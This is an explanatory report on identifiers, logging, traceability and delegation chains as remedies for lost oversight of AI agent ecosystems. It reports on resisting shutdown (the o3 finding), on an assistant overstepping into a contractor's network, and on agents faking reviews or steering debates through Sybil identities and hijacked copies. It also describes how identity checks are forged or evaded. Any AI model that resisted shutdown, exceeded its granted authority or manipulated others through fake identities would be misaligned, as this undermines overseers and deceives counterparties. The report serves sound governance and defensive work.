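# Agent identity, logging and traceability as a remedy for lost oversight of AI agent ecosystems

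## What oversight of AI agents could be lost, and the remedy proposed

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and continues until it finishes the task or someone stops it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent because it lets the system detect that a strategy has failed and try another. The model does the planning, while ordinary software called the harness turns its output into actions and feeds the results back to it. The harness may also pause for a person's approval.

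Four parties matter when working out who is responsible for an agent's actions. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator deploys and configures the agent. The operator is often the principal, but a shop may also buy a customer-service agent from a supplier that sets it up and runs it. The vendor hosts the model that the agent calls and keeps account records of those calls. A counterparty is whoever or whatever the agent deals with, such as a customer, a booking website or another agent. When different companies fill these roles, each sees a different part of what the agent does. The booking website receives only the requests sent to it, while the vendor sees the model's inputs and outputs but not necessarily what happens afterwards. Operators also commonly run many copies of one agent at once, called instances, each with its own instructions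 and history. These instances can behave quite differently, so the product's name is not enough to identify which one did something.

Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected their agents to each other on purpose. When different employees' agents did interact, they did so through shared documents, calendars and code. Consumers gave their agents more freedom. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026, let people's agents check in to flights and work through customer-service systems without a list of approved counterparties. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Concern about agent ecosystems is therefore partly a forecast and partly a description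 of what already happens.

### Three settings, and what oversight means

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an insurer that runs its own claims-processing agents can read every log, change any permission and shut down all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, on agreed rules. Each organisation still governs its own agents but cannot inspect anyone else's, so the shared framework has to provide common identifiers, incident reports and joint tests. In an open environment, agents meet over public infrastructure and no authority governs them all. Standards are voluntary, and Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that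 any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative.

Where an organisation deploys its AI agents affects who can restore lost oversight. An insurer can require its own agents to carry identifiers, and a marketplace can make identifiers a condition of entry. On the open internet, there may be no body with the authority to issue them.

The same authors define oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. With a single agent, this depends on whether a reviewer can keep up with and understand what they read. People have lost oversight of a whole ecosystem when they can no longer see, understand or correct what the population of agents does, which can happen even if every agent has a conscientious owner. Reid and colleagues call one version of this the population-scale monitoring gap, where an organisation can fully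 observe its own agents but not the wider pattern in which they take part.

Several features of AI agents make oversight harder. Actions and messages multiply with the number of agents, and a failure can spread through a system faster than any procedure that relies on escalation to a human. Instances of one design share its flaws, so they can all fail at once, which seldom happens in a workforce of people who think independently. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that rapidly moves money between institutions. One such agent may cause no trouble, but vast numbers of them could cause a crash. Each owner would see only an ordinary transfer in their own log.

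Some harms, such as scam calls and spam, go uncorrected because it is hard to find out who caused them. Others come from structural dynamics, which are patterns that arise when many agents interact or compete and that no single agent's misconduct explains. For example, automated trading programs reacted to one another's trades during the sudden fall in US share prices in May 2010.

### Where the remedy comes from

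The proposed remedy is to give every agent an identifier, record what it does, and trace its actions to a person or organisation that must answer for them. An identifier is a label that picks out one agent or instance. It proves nothing by itself, so designers pair it with credentials, which are statements about the holder that an issuer signs and others can check. An activity log is a time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions. Attribution means linking an observed action to the session, account, operator or cause behind it. A system has traceability when people can do this reliably and soon enough to be useful.

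Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, developed the proposal with changing groups of co-authors in three papers written in 2024 and 2025. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues note that people who hand tasks to employees, company managers or officials can check on them through, for example, performance reviews, audits and freedom-of-information requests. They argue that people who hand tasks to AI agents need a counterpart to these checks. They call it visibility, meaning information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they do so.

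The paper assesses three measures for overseeing AI agents. Identifiers attached to an agent's outputs show a counterparty that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring flags or blocks suspicious actions and need not store anything. Activity logs keep a record for later investigation. The measures are meant mainly for what the paper calls deployers, companies that run agents or models for users (vendors, and often operators too), because they already have access to the agent's inputs and outputs.

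*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the identifier in more detail. One model for it is an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance and incident history. Each ID belongs to an instance, roughly one chat session, and carries or links to information such as past incidents or the IDs of any sub-agents the instance has started. The IDs are meant to help in cases where a user cannot verify that a system holds a safety certification, an investigator does not know whom to investigate after an incident, or someone faced with a malfunctioning system does not know whom to contact to shut it down.

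A year later, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) broadened the scope to all the technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they interact with the world. They compare this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which regulate the road, as distinct from measures that train drivers. They want it to attribute actions to agents and people, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

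Identity binding, as Chan and colleagues call it, is the part of the proposal that bears most directly on accountability. Someone authenticates the legal identity of a person or company, then links it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a car to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when, for example, legal action requires it. Chan and colleagues expect identity binding mainly to make counterparties more willing to deal with an agent, since they would know someone was accountable for it, and to deter people from misusing agents.

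The approach may work better for agents than it does for people. Designers can make an AI agent record its activities automatically and in detail, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) infers from this that an agent's actions are arguably more legible, on some level, than those of a human acting for someone else. But the paper also describes visibility into agents as limited, because they act too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring, and because their workings remain opaque.

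By 2026 the idea had moved from research papers into international guidance. Researchers, AI developers and government bodies who met in Singapore that May set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of these, traceable identity, calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and for credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent cannot pass on. These are meant to let a counterparty verify what it is dealing with, let investigators work out afterwards which agent took an action, and let someone intervene when an agent breaks down or does damage. The three functions correspond almost one to one with the gaps described in the 2024 paper on IDs. Intervention differs somewhat from the other two, because being able to stop an agent is useful whether or not anyone is to blame.

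### The argument in four premises

Nobody cited so far claims that identifiers, logs and tracing would be enough to restore oversight. Still, the hope is easy to form, and it deserves a statement clear enough to test. Four premises would carry it:

1. Coverage: the agents that matter carry identifiers and leave records.
2. Tracing: investigators can follow a harm to a responsible party in useful time.
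3. Accountability: institutions can make that party answer, and the expectation of having to answer changes how people build and use agents.
4. Reduction: the risk consists of harms that have such a party behind them.

If all four hold, the risk from agent ecosystems becomes an ordinary accountability problem, meaning that harm still occurs but familiar institutions know how to handle it. A hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues is an example. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace, then notices that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company has a real problem, but everyone can tell whose agent made the purchase, the fault lies in the company's own permission system, and the marketplace has a dispute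 process.

Not every agent needs an identifier. An agent that sorts someone's holiday photographs can go without one, whereas Chan and colleagues consider IDs most warranted for large financial transactions and contact with humans. It is harder to ensure that the dangerous agents are covered. The 2024 visibility paper expected deployers to account for a substantial fraction of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were then available only through them. In 2026, Reid and colleagues are more pessimistic about open environments. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer, and no participant can compel them to carry an identifier.

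The paper on IDs gives an example of tracing. A user's agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different companies, and directs each of them to make scam calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police trace the sub-agents to the original agent, and then to the user. This fails if the user chooses a company that attaches no IDs or runs the agents privately, unless the telephone service refuses to connect agents without IDs. Speed also matters, since a trace that takes a month does little about a failure that spread within hours. Real incidents can test this premise, including the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

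Accountability means that a party must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In practice, that party has to be a person or an organisation. Reid and colleagues observe that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails that constrain it. Naming that party makes accountability possible, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that identity binding leaves open how to allocate liability for what agents do.

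With enough effort, engineers, companies and lawmakers might make the premises of coverage, tracing and accountability true. Reduction is different because it is a claim about what the risk consists of, and better records will not make it true if it is false. The main reason to doubt it is Reid and colleagues' point that failures in systems of many agents cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so governance has to aim at the interacting system. The doubt grows if the danger includes what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their institutions through many separate, lawful decisions to rely on AI.

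A defender of the premise could reply that joining records from many agents through their identifiers may reveal a collective pattern that is not visible in any single log. Chan and colleagues suggest, for instance, that monitors could treat correlated price movements as a sign of collusion among agents. A regulator that can see the pattern can then hold someone responsible for it, as governments have done with pollution from many small sources. The strength of this reply depends on whether the party named could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. If an owner who held back would only have lost the business to a competitor, naming that owner identifies a participant but not anyone able to stop the process.

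Shortfalls in the premises also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten serious harms come from agents with identifiers, that investigators trace nine in ten of those in time, and that institutions hold someone to account in nine in ten of the traced cases. Institutions would then hold someone to account for about 73 per cent of serious harms. This calculation leaves out deterrence, which would reduce the number of harms, and assumes that every harm has a responsible party.

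### Sufficient, necessary or helpful

Traceability could be sufficient to restore oversight, necessary for it, or merely helpful. The four premises together defend sufficiency, a claim that the people who proposed the remedy explicitly reject. Chan and colleagues write that visibility "is not by itself sufficient", since those whom agents harm may lack the power to intervene even when they know exactly what happened. In a blog post summarising the paper, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan adds that someone must have effective processes for acting on the information, and that delays could be harmful given the pace of AI progress.

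Chan and colleagues also make limited claims for agent infrastructure. They describe it as a platform for policies and norms, say it is not a complete solution, and set aside diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment. The structure of the Singapore principles also suggests that traceable identity is only a partial remedy. Failures that emerge from agents' interactions fall under a separate principle, multi-agent stability, which would be redundant if traceable identity dealt with them.

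Some papers claim that a remedy is necessary, but mostly one broader than traceability. The visibility paper says that addressing the risks of agents requires visibility, which includes real-time monitoring and aggregate statistics as well as named agents. The infrastructure paper calls agent infrastructure "indispensable" to ecosystems of agents, but that infrastructure includes communication protocols and ways of undoing an agent's actions as well as IDs. Reid and colleagues come closest to claiming that identity itself is necessary. They write that attribution collapses without it, because a log entry is attributable only if someone can reliably bind it to the agent that produced it.

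That makes identity necessary for attribution, but it does not show that identity is necessary for safety. Several protections work without identifying the agent. Chan and colleagues point out that tools for reviewing an agent's actions before they take effect, and for reversing them afterwards, are useful immediately even if few others adopt them. An ID, by contrast, is useful only if other parties recognise it. An operator can also limit how fast its agent acts and how many resources it consumes without telling anyone who the agent is.

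Much of what the proposers recommend would be helpful rather than essential. Chan and colleagues ask only for limited experimentation with IDs, and would still let agents without them use online services. They acknowledge that in their scam-call example, police could instead ask internet providers to trace the callers' addresses, so the IDs might save investigators time without making anything new possible.

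*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on the security blog Schneier on Security, reaches a similar conclusion but starts from greater alarm. It warns of a cascade among millions of agents, each doing exactly what it is meant to do. It proposes a universal ID system for agents as one possible response, alongside more research funding and tests of how different companies' models interact. The article argues that such IDs would make communication smoother and systems more transparent and accountable, but it does not explain how they would halt a cascade in which no agent had misbehaved.

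## Identity: what an agent identifier identifies

"The agent" can mean several things, and an identifier can attach to any of them. Suppose a customer asks a travel company's agent to reserve one hotel room, and by morning the hotel has received forty bookings in that customer's name. The hotel, the travel company and the agent's vendor all want to know which agent made the bookings, but each needs a different kind of answer.

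| Level | What it is in this case | Question that its name helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that chose the actions | Could agents that other companies built on this model make the same mistake? |
| Product | The agent software, with its harness and tools | Which version needs a fix? |
| Deployment | The product as the travel company configured it | Did the company forget to set a booking limit? |
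| Instance | The running copy that served this customer | Which copy should someone stop? |
| Session | One continuous stretch of that copy's work | Which instructions or web pages came before the repeated bookings? |
| Sub-agent | A helper that the instance started | Did a helper make the bookings, and which agent started it? |
| Principal | The customer | On whose behalf did the agent book, and whom should the hotel contact? |

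An identifier for one level is seldom enough to answer a question about another. If the hotel's records show only the model's name, nobody can tell from them which running copy to stop. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that legislation can have the same gap. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, requires them to assess the risk that a model will evade human control, but it does not specify how to attribute an evasion when one system spans millions of instances and starts its own sub-agents.

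With the instance IDs that Chan and colleagues propose, the hotel could look up information at several of these levels from a single ID. Each ID would have one part shared by all instances of a system and another part unique to the instance. The information attached to the ID, which they call attributes, may concern the instance alone or something wider. For example, a record of past incidents could cover this instance, everything the same user has run, or every version of the system.

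Existing labels are less helpful. An API token, the secret string a program presents to an online service, usually identifies a user or device to that service alone. If the travel agent misbehaves at a hotel site and an airline site, the two sites cannot tell from their tokens that they are dealing with the same agent. A user account identifies the user, but not which of that user's agents is acting.

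An ID scheme also needs rules for where one instance ends and the next begins. When a user reloads a saved session, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the old ID, since earlier incidents still help to explain the agent's behaviour. When a user asks for a second answer and continues the conversation from both, each branch gets its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. The paper justifies these conventions by their usefulness to a counterparty or an investigator, not by a theory of what an agent is. They suit chatbots best, because the paper's working definition of an instance leaves out memory that carries over between sessions, which long-running agents increasingly have.

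### What each check proves

Several kinds of evidence can help a counterparty decide whether to believe an identifier it receives. A credential might show, for example, that a testing company examined this agent in June. Software attestation is signed evidence about which program is running, usually from the machine or platform that runs it. Proof of personhood shows that a unique human is behind an account, without necessarily revealing who that person is. It does not identify any AI system.

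SPIFFE, a standard that gives cryptographic identities to software in data centres, attests which machine or container (an isolated package of running software) is in use. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) note in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that it does not attest which model weights are running. A travel company could therefore use SPIFFE to prove that its booking software runs on its own servers without proving anything about the model that makes the decisions.

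Chan and colleagues list three ways to misuse an ID. An attacker can alter it on its way to the counterparty, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, digital signatures expose forgery, and cryptographically tying an ID to particular outputs makes it possible to detect when the ID is attached to the wrong agent. A genuine ID can still carry wrong information. By April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model's properties, so a valid ID could have linked to an outdated description.

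#### A signed web request

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard for agents and other automated programs that visit websites. Until now, such programs have mostly identified themselves by a name in each request, which anyone can copy, or by their network address, which may belong to a cloud company that rents it to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that the program's provider sign every request instead.

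1. The travel company generates a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone can use the matching public key to check those signatures, but not to produce them.
2. The company publishes the public key in a small file, called a key directory, at a fixed address on its website. Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, also asks operators to register their directory with it.
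3. When the agent requests a page from the hotel, its software adds three headers, which are lines of machine-readable information. One gives the address of the key directory. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, such as the hotel's web address, together with a creation time, an expiry time and a random value for single use. The last contains the signature.
4. The hotel's site, or a service such as Cloudflare acting for it, obtains the public key from the directory. In Cloudflare's version, the software checks that the signature has not expired and that a tag marks it as Web Bot Auth. It then reconstructs the text that the sender should have signed, and tests the signature against that text and the public key.
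5. If the signature matches, the site can attribute the request to the directory's address. It then applies its own rules about whom to admit.

A successful check proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The check also does not prove that the request is new. In Cloudflare's example the signature is valid for an hour, so someone who intercepted the request might send it again within that time.

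*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes Web Bot Auth as a way for an agent platform to authenticate itself to a web server. The hotel would therefore learn that the forty bookings came through the travel company, but not which customer's instance made them. The standard helps honest operators who want websites to recognise them across visits. An operator with a bad record can abandon its address and set up another, which Meunier and Major do not try to prevent.

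A valid signature also does not show that an AI model took part, since an ordinary script can sign with the same key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) therefore proposes a kind of reverse CAPTCHA (the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs). A site generates a set of facts, writes them into a long passage and asks a question about it that a simple script should be unable to answer. Eight language models answered 96.5 per cent of these challenges correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A spammer could still pay for a model to pass the test, but doing so for every submission would make mass spam more expensive. Passing the test is evidence that a model is present, but it does not show which model it is or whose.

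#### Decentralised identifiers and name registries

Web Bot Auth requires the agent's provider to have a web address, but a decentralised identifier (DID) does not. Ramil and colleagues describe a DID as a globally unique string that its holder creates from a public key, with no central registrar. Looking up the string returns a document listing the holder's public keys and contact points. To check a DID, the counterparty sends the agent a message of its own choosing, the agent signs it with its private key, and the counterparty tests the signature against the listed public key. A valid signature proves that the agent controls the private key and doesn't merely know the DID.

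Verifiable credentials add information to a DID. An issuer signs a claim about the DID, such as the name of the agent's owner, and the agent presents it when a counterparty asks. The counterparty verifies the issuer's signature and checks a registry, often a blockchain, to see whether the issuer has withdrawn the claim. These checks prove that the issuer made the claim and that nobody has altered it, but the claim's accuracy depends on how carefully the issuer investigated.

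Reid and colleagues consider the standards for DIDs and credentials mature but see no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. They also point out that without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce that it has been withdrawn. Current systems therefore use short-lived credentials and reissue them often, which works badly for long-running agents.

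Name registries are modeled on the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. An agent name service lets agents find one another in a similar way. The counterparty looks up an agent's name and receives the details it needs to contact the agent and check its signatures. Ramil and colleagues review an earlier security framework that includes such a service. Web Bot Auth also uses domain names, because the address of a key directory normally contains one and whoever controls the domain vouches for the keys.

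A successful lookup proves only that whoever controls the name published the entry, not that they are honest or are the company the visitor had in mind. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a hotel chain's name can pass the check, because they control the misspelt name. Domains also change hands, so the same name may belong to a different owner a year later.

### Copies, replacements, sub-agents and shared keys

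These checks all assume there is one definite thing to identify. That assumption is harder to make for AI agents because operators can copy, modify and split them very easily. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification ties each action to a human principal. Thick identification tells agents apart as actors in their own right, each with stable and coherent goals. Four difficult cases show how much thin identification can do.

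Suppose an operator makes a thousand copies of an agent and one of them sends a fraudulent invoice. Whether "the same agent" acted depends partly on whether the operator copied the model alone, the model with its instructions, or its whole history of interactions as well. A hash of the model, a short string computed from its weights, is identical for all thousand copies, but separate instance IDs would tell them apart. A victim who wants compensation needs to identify only the principal. The people who have to repair the system also need to know whether an outsider hijacked a single copy or every copy has the same flaw. They would stop one copy in the first case and all thousand in the second, without having to decide whether the copies were one agent.

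An operator can replace the model behind an agent while its DID and its Web Bot Auth address stay the same, because neither depends on the model. Chan and colleagues would change the part of the identifier that names the system, but a counterparty has to trust the operator or vendor to do so honestly. Ramil and colleagues describe how someone might build a good reputation with one model and then secretly swap in a malicious one.

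Their remedy combines the model's hash with a record of the agent's behavior, including its response times and how often it refuses requests. In their example, an agent is documented as answering in under 200 milliseconds but takes 220, and the mismatch raises a flag. The mismatch is weak evidence that the model was swapped because, as they acknowledge, overloaded hardware could also cause it. A substitute that matched the original on the chosen measures would raise no flag. They leave out special hardware that might attest which model is running, so a distant counterparty cannot confirm directly that the published hash matches the running model.

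When a new model replaces the one behind a travel company's booking agent, the agent remains the same for the purpose of commitments, because a hotel can hold the company to a booking whichever model made it. For predicting behaviour, it is a different agent, because its track record describes a model no longer in use. Knowing the principal identifies who must honour the booking, but not who caused a failure, because the vendor may have changed the model without telling the operator.

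Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose AI assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service running on another company's model, and uses a group of small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the instance that authorised the connection. An observer could count one AI agent in this case, or several dozen.

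Links between the IDs of agents and their sub-agents, like those in the scam-call example, make the count unnecessary, but they are easy to break. A user can paste the contents of one session into a new one by hand, and a vendor may not notice when a user's own software combines two of the vendor's instances. Even when the household is identified, accountability requires knowing which sub-agent made the decision, because the user, the outside service or a developer could be at fault. Whether anyone had authorized that sub-agent to act is a separate question.

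When two agents share a key, a signature can't show which of them made it. If both belong to the same company, outsiders can still hold that company responsible, though the company will need other records to find the faulty agent. A stolen key is more serious because the signature leads investigators to the victim of the theft. They know who registered the key but not who the agent's principal is. Chan and colleagues warn that this could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to defend themselves, and they advise against treating an ID as the only or conclusive evidence.

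In these four cases, investigators can do most of their work with records of which copy, model version and key took part, without deciding how many agents there were. But Arbel and colleagues think thin identification will not be enough, because a principal may be bankrupt, dead or in another country, and even a careful one cannot foresee or monitor every decision an agent makes. They compare punishing only the principal to a legal system that could punish a supermarket for an employee's killing spree but never the employee. They want the law to be able to penalise AI agents directly, for example by confiscating assets the agents control.

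Such penalties would need thick identification, which Arbel and colleagues explain with an example. Anna gets the blame whenever she or her twin, Betty, misbehaves. Punishing Anna does nothing to restrain Betty if Betty does not care about her. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, only punishing both will work. Similarly, a thousand copies of an AI would count as one agent if they pursued a shared goal, but as a thousand agents if each cared only about its own task. None of the identifiers and signatures described so far track goals.

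Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged attempts to shut it down. Models that resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt included a statement that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to copies. The experiment does not establish that, because the added statement also made the shutdown sound more final, which alone might have changed the models' behaviour.

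Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own, to avoid having to count agents. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the entity's digital certificate, no matter how many copies had contributed to it. They predict that the AI systems in charge would share control only with systems that have the same goals, because a mistake could make them lose resources they need. The prediction is untested and assumes that AI agents have goals stable enough for the threat of losing assets to influence them. The owners' names would be useful even if the prediction proved wrong.

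### One party posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to pose as many participants. This works against any system that relies on the number of participants, whether through votes, ratings or apparent consensus. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, showed how easy it can be to create such identities.

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, is the original source of the figures of 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 human owners. Wiz examined the site in late January 2026 by browsing it as an ordinary visitor would. Within minutes it found a key in the site's publicly visible code that let anyone read and change the entire database. The database held roughly 88 registered agents for each owner. The site did not limit how fast agents could be registered, so a simple program could have created millions more. People could also post as "agents"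 by sending an ordinary web request, and the platform did not check whether an AI system was involved.

The database also contained every agent's API token. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes such a token as effectively an agent's proof of identity, since whoever holds it can act as the agent. An attacker could therefore take over existing agents as well as invent new ones. Moltbook's maintainer repaired the database over a few hours on 31 January and 1 February, with help from Wiz.

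These figures do not show that 1.5 million fake participants were working together. The number of owners is a count of accounts, and one person could have opened several. A few owners with very many agents could also have raised the average to 88, and running many agents is not in itself an attack. Many of the agents may have done nothing after registration. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covered 175,036 unique agents, using data collected from the launch until 29 March. The study could not determine whether any given agent acted autonomously or under human direction, because Moltbook still did not verify this.

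Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in those same months. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* reports an internal message in which the Meta executive Vishal Shah praised the network as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". The weakness Wiz found is a reason to be cautious about that description, because a link from an agent to an owner's account is only as reliable as the platform's checks on who opened the account and who can use the agent's token.

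Better identifiers alone would not prevent a Sybil attack. A well-designed scheme ensures that no two agents share an identifier, but it does not necessarily stop one party from obtaining a thousand. Each could have its own DID and private key and pass every signature check. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that registers several identities and uses some of them to write favourable reviews of another. A cautious counterparty who consults the reviews would mistake these technically valid identities for many independent customers who trust the business.

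If each agent is bound to a principal, the review system can trace all the favourable reviews to one person and treat them as one opinion or discard them. That person can still run a thousand agents but gains no extra votes. This works only if it is hard for one person to create many principals, since an attacker could otherwise invent a thousand owners. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend at most one root credential per person, from which all of that person's agent credentials would derive. Online services already try to limit duplicate accounts with identity documents, telephone numbers or credit cards, but Reid and colleagues note that these checks are not easy to scale.

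The review system can count agents correctly without knowing the person's name, because a proof of personhood could show that several agents belong to the same anonymous individual. Someone seeking compensation needs the name, or an intermediary who can disclose it, so a scheme could resist Sybil attacks and still leave victims with nobody to sue. A register of legal owners would give victims a name, but one person could still pose as many by using dozens of shell companies.

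Binding is less effective when the attacker uses other people's agents. People may lend or sell their credentials, and an attacker can hijack agents belonging to many unrelated principals. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker controlled a minority of the agents in a group debate and used confident arguments to steer the group towards the attacker's preferred answer. If the hijacked agents had different owners, tracing each one to its principal would make them look more independent than they were. For such cases, Reid and colleagues suggest statistical methods like those online marketplaces use to find fake reviews, which look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, whoever owns them.

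## Delegation: proving on whose authority an agent acts

Even if the hotel with the forty bookings has identified the instance that made them and the customer it was serving, the hotel does not know whether the customer authorised forty bookings, one or none. That depends on the authority the customer granted, which the customer can limit or withdraw while the agent's identifier stays the same.

Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* describes a webinar on 11 November 2026 in which Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, distinguished three legal concepts. Representation is the basis for acting for another person or entity, such as a child or a company. A mandate is a defined grant of authority. Delegation means passing that authority on where the rules permit. Engineers use "delegation" more loosely, and usually include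 the first grant from a person to an agent.

Eichholtzer also rated how well existing government infrastructure supports the checks a public service should make before it lets an agent act. She rated it strong for authenticating the person who approves an action, since national ID systems already do this. She rated it partial for establishing on whose behalf the agent acts, and weak for proving that someone may represent a company, where proof often rests on administrative records alone. Infrastructure for confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built".

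These ratings are one specialist's judgement, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, gives a similar picture. It found that authentication was the most mature function and that existing standards could handle simple grants of authority, but that no production-ready standard could trace authority through several agents. Some countries have filled part of the gap. For example, Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations service lets online services check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation.

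### One trip, three grants

Nadia is going to a conference in Lisbon and authorises an AI travel agent to spend up to $1,200 on the trip. The travel agent asks another company's booking agent to reserve the hotel, and the booking agent asks a payment agent to pay for it. Eichholtzer recommends that every grant name the principal, whoever makes the grant (the grantor) and whoever will act on it. It should also state what the actor may do and within what limits, whether it may act alone or only jointly with others, how long the grant lasts, whether it is still in force, and whether the actor may delegate further. If each agent may act alone, Nadia's grants might look like this:

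| | To the travel agent | To the booking agent | To the payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Nadia | Nadia | Nadia |
| Grantor | Nadia | Travel agent | Booking agent |
| Permitted act | Arrange flights and a hotel for 9–12 March | Reserve one hotel room for those nights | Pay this hotel for this reservation |
| Limit | $1,200 in total | $500 | $468, once |
| Valid for | Seven days | One day | Five minutes |
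| May delegate further? | Yes, parts of the trip | Yes, payment only | No |

Engineers call this progressive narrowing "scope attenuation." If it works, an attacker who hijacks the payment agent can use Nadia's authority only to pay the right hotel $468.

Many proposals for the first grant build on OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an online account without handing over their password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three signed tokens. A user ID token from an identity provider shows who Nadia is, and an agent ID token describes the travel agent. Nadia signs the third, a delegation token, which authorises the agent to act for her. It contains the limits on the agent, conditions such as an expiry time, and perhaps a summary of the agent's goal. A service accepts the delegation token only if that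 token refers to a valid user token and a properly issued agent token.

For the second grant, the travel agent could ask an authorisation server to issue a narrower token for the booking agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that this keeps control in one place and makes grants easier to withdraw, but adds delay. Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits instead let the travel agent make the narrower token itself, without contacting the issuer. If Nadia then changes her mind, there is no clear way to cancel tokens that agents have already passed on. The paper suggests capping the number of times each token can be used, to limit the damage when a cancellation arrives late.

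The service that receives the request at the end of the chain has to check more than the last grant. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, proposes that the service check every link and reject the whole chain if any grant is wider than the one before it. Suppose the travel agent, whose own limit is $1,200, gave the booking agent a limit of $2,000, and the booking agent authorised a payment of $1,500. The payment is within the booking agent's limit, so a service that compared only the last two grants would accept it.

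Checking every link can still miss overspending. The travel agent could authorize a hotel-booking agent to spend $800 and a flight-booking agent to spend another $800. Each grant is narrower than Nadia's, but together they exceed her cap by $400. Someone has to keep a running total across both branches.

Permissions are harder to compare than amounts. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so a machine may be unable to tell whether one company's "manage reservation" is broader than another's "book lodging". They also found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable chain of grants.

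Limits that nobody encodes can be lost as a request passes between agents. Nadia may ask for a refundable room within walking distance of the conference. The travel agent might pass this on as "central, refundable", and the booking agent might search only for rooms in Lisbon under $500. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on intent security lists this risk as "multi-hop intent drift". The IETF develops internet standards and publishes drafts that individuals submit.

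OAuth already works well when one organisation controls both the agent and the services it uses, as when an employee's assistant queries the company's own databases. But Nadia's chain crosses several companies. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an individual IETF draft from July, observes that no current specification combines the relevant OAuth extensions into a coherent framework for agents. It proposes such a framework, as do several competing drafts.

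### Borrowed logins and missing grants

Nadia could avoid all this by giving the travel agent her hotel password. The hotel's site would then record a booking by Nadia, and nobody could tell from that record whether she or the agent had made it. The agent could also do anything her account allows, regardless of the limits she had in mind.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls this impersonation. It recommends an "on-behalf-of" token instead, with separate fields for the user who granted authority and the agent using it. The hotel can then record both. Such tokens are harder to use with agents that operate a browser as a person would, because those agents bypass the interfaces where services check them.

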